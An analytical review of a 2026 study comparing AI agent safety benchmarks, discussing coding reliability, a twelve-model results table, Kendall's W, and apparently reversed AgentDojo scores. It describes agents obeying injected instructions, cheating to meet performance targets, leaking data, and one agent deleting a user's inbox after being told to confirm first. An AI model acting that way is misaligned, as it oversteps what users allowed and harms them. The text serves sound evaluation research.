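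None of the forty benchmarks tests whether safety instructions survive when an agent's context is summarised. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software often replaces the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Suppose the clerk tells the office assistant in the morning to ask before paying anyone new. By the afternoon, the assistant has read 200 invoices, and the summary lists the suppliers and amounts but leaves out the instruction. The assistant then pays a new supplier without asking, although nobody has attacked it or poisoned its memory.

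Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 case where an OpenClaw user told the agent to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete their inbox. They attribute incidents of this kind to compaction, when the software summarises the agent's context. A simple benchmark could test for this by giving an agent a rule, running some sessions until compaction occurs and others just short of that point, and comparing how often the agent breaks the rule. The seven benchmarks can't provide this comparison, however many poisoning attacks they include.

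*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, most of them not about agents, and found a similar bias. By its count, 81% test only predefined, known risks.

### One person assigned the codes

The coverage counts depend on judgements that the first author made alone. Three language models then checked the completed table of 450 cells (45 works by ten risks) and left 99.1% of them unchallenged. Li and colleagues say this is not independent coding and probably overstates reliability, because the models saw the existing answers first. Most cells are also easy to judge, which inflates the figure. Only 53 of the 450 mark a main focus, and it is obvious, for example, that a test of household robots isn't about prompt injection.

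They report no such check for the six axes of method, where some codes look doubtful. They count AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, among the four benchmarks that use containers, but its four original environments are simulations. Only the terminal tasks added in the Inspect Evals version need a container, and Li and colleagues left those tasks out of their own experiment. They also count AgentHarm as measuring only safety, although it includes harmless versions of its tasks. Corrections like these would shift the totals by one or two but would not change the overall pattern. A second person coding all 40 benchmarks without seeing the first codes would show how many more corrections are needed.

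### Twelve models, four benchmarks

For the experiment, Li and colleagues compared twelve models on AgentHarm (will the agent carry out a harmful request?), AgentDojo and InjecAgent (will it obey injected instructions?) and ODCV-Bench. The last of these, which two of the study's authors helped to create, tests whether an agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. They ran 50 cases per model on AgentHarm and InjecAgent and up to 250 on AgentDojo, and took the ODCV-Bench scores from that benchmark's published results. The figures are percentages of unsafe results as they report them:

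| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6 | 55 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12 | 89 | 0 | 35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16 | 76 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
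| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

To measure agreement among all four benchmarks, they use Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models, with 1 for the safest, and each model's ranks are added up. If there are $m$ benchmarks and $n$ models, $R_i$ is the total for model $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average total, then

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}.$$

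W is 1 if every benchmark gives the same order and 0 if every model ends up with the same total. (Ties require a correction to the denominator.)

Suppose three benchmarks all rank three models in the order A, B, C. The totals are 3, 6 and 9, the squared differences from the average of 6 add up to 18, and

$$W = \frac{12 \times 18}{9 \times 24} = 1.$$

Now suppose one benchmark gives the order C, B, A instead. The totals are 5, 6 and 7, the squared differences add to 2, and W falls to 0.11, even though the other two benchmarks still agree perfectly.

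For the eleven models with complete scores, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94. The p-value means that random rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time. With four benchmarks, random rankings give an average W of 0.25, so these benchmarks agree even less than chance would normally produce. (If tied models share a rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19 and a p-value of about 0.67. The difference may come from the way the study handled the ten models tied at zero on InjecAgent, and it doesn't affect the conclusion.)

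### Are the AgentDojo scores upside down?

The AgentDojo column is suspicious. It lists a 100% attack success rate for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ranks Grok 4.20, the worst model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, as the safest. An AgentDojo attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task, so a 100% rate would mean that these models completed every such task.

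Other results from AgentDojo are far lower. The standard attack in the Inspect Evals version, which Li and colleagues appear to have used, succeeded 8.5% of the time against the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% of the time against GPT-4o. The fixed-goal attacks in *On Task, Off Track* succeeded on the first try at most 2.2% of the time against each of the seven models tested. On another benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026) reports success rates of 5% or less for standard injections against GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

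The mistake could have happened when Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. The Inspect Evals documentation describes that score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite. If the software returned the attack success rate, subtracting it from one would make the safest models look the most vulnerable. Developers' own reports can cause the same confusion. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI publishes a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic publishes an attack success rate. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 for robustness on OpenAI's test, which would make the model seem almost defenceless if misread as an attack success rate.

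Li and colleagues attribute the scores of 100% to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. They also point out that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's main environments, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the scores were reversed. A few complete run logs would be enough to check whether they are, but the study's released files contain only summaries.

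If the AgentDojo column is reversed, the main result reverses too. Recalculating from the published table with those scores flipped gives a W of about 0.56 and a p-value of about 0.01, so the benchmarks would agree more than chance can easily explain. Much of that agreement comes from Grok, which would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, and the other three benchmarks give a W of about 0.48 and a p-value of about 0.17. The corrected data would therefore suggest some agreement, but not establish it for models in general.

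### Do the two injection benchmarks agree?

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test indirect prompt injection, so a disagreement between them would be more informative than one between tests of different risks. The study doesn't report their correlation, but the table has enough data to calculate it. Kendall's tau measures how consistently two benchmarks order each pair of models, from −1 (always the opposite order) to 1 (always the same order). The version used here adjusts for ties and is about −0.25 for these two benchmarks, or 0.25 if the AgentDojo column's scale is reversed.

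Neither figure means much, because ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, which leaves 45 of the 66 model pairs tied. Grok's score of 2% is a single successful attack out of 50. If that attack had failed, the correlation would have been 0.04 instead of −0.25. InjecAgent is too easy for most of these models, even in the harder setting that Li and colleagues chose, so these scores can't show whether it agrees with AgentDojo.

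Models that score zero on InjecAgent can still differ in safety. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested some of the same models on legal work with injected instructions. Attacks succeeded about 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 10% to 12% against Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B was 31%, partly because it overlooked some of the injected text.

### What the experiment can and can't support

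Even with correct scores, four benchmarks would be a small sample of 40. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the benchmarks disagree. With four benchmarks and eleven models, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so moderate agreement could easily go undetected. The ranks are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 ties for first on AgentHarm and Qwen 3.5 35B comes ninth, but their 95% confidence intervals (1% to 13% and 8% to 29%) overlap.

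The larger problem is the word "contradictory". AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses a malicious user, while ODCV-Bench tests whether it cheats under pressure to meet a target, so an agent can do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction. Li and colleagues themselves write that the benchmarks may measure independent dimensions of safety. On that reading, a firm worried about doctored e-mails should look at injection tests and shouldn't treat a good AgentHarm score as evidence that an agent will resist such e-mails.

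Tests of one risk on one model give better evidence that the choice of benchmark matters. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) ran multi-step attacks on browser agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of the 140 valid attempts succeeded. All 40 attempts to reproduce attacks that earlier papers had reported as effective also failed. Yet in a second paper, injected instructions in legal documents worked against GPT-5.4 more than half the time. Neither paper reruns the twelve-model experiment, but together they support a narrower version of its conclusion, that a model's resistance to injection depends heavily on the test.

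### Eight things a benchmark should report

Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard. Some of its items would help readers reconstruct the threat model, while the others concern the quality of the measurement:

| What to report | What it would reveal about the threat model |
|---|---|
| The threat model and the agent's level of authority | Who or what causes harm, by which route, and what the agent is allowed to do |
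| How realistic the environment is | Some of the assumptions |
| A joint measure of safety and usefulness | Nothing directly |
| How often the agent refuses harmless tasks | Nothing directly |
| Harm weighted by severity | Which losses matter most |
| Variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals | Nothing directly |
| How people checked a language-model judge | How reliably the test applies its definition of failure |
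| Correlation with tests of general capability | Nothing directly |

The first item is the most important for this purpose, but it needs more detail. "Indirect prompt injection against an agent that can make payments" arguably satisfies it but omits how many times the attacker may try. In Anthropic's test with a graphical interface, allowing more attempts raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 78.6%. A usable statement would also name the assets, what the attacker knows, and the exact event that counts as failure. Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench* comes closer. It starts from OWASP's agent threats and describes types of attack, such as a forged administrator's record. It also includes ordinary support tickets with no attack and scores usefulness and security separately.

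The joint measure is more debatable because it could give very different agents the same score. Suppose one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, all safely, and another completes 95 but leaks data in 35 of them. Both completed 60 tasks safely, but few firms would consider them equally good. In an exercise with South Korea's AI safety institute, Singapore AISI (2026) found that agents often finished a task while mishandling data, such as by sending it to the wrong people. The institutes recommend evaluating capability and data safety separately. Publishing the joint score alongside the two separate ones would satisfy both proposals.

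Many benchmarks don't meet much simpler requirements. In the study's comparison table, 26 of the 45 works lack a count of tasks or tools. Developers' reports also omit results. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 doesn't break down attack success by type of environment, and Google's report on Gemini 3 gives improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates.

The standard should also specify whether a higher score means a safer or less safe agent, and include a check that the scoring works that way. Testers could run two dummy agents through the benchmark, one that carries out every injected instruction and one that ignores them all. If the first agent gets an attack success rate of 0%, the scale is reversed.
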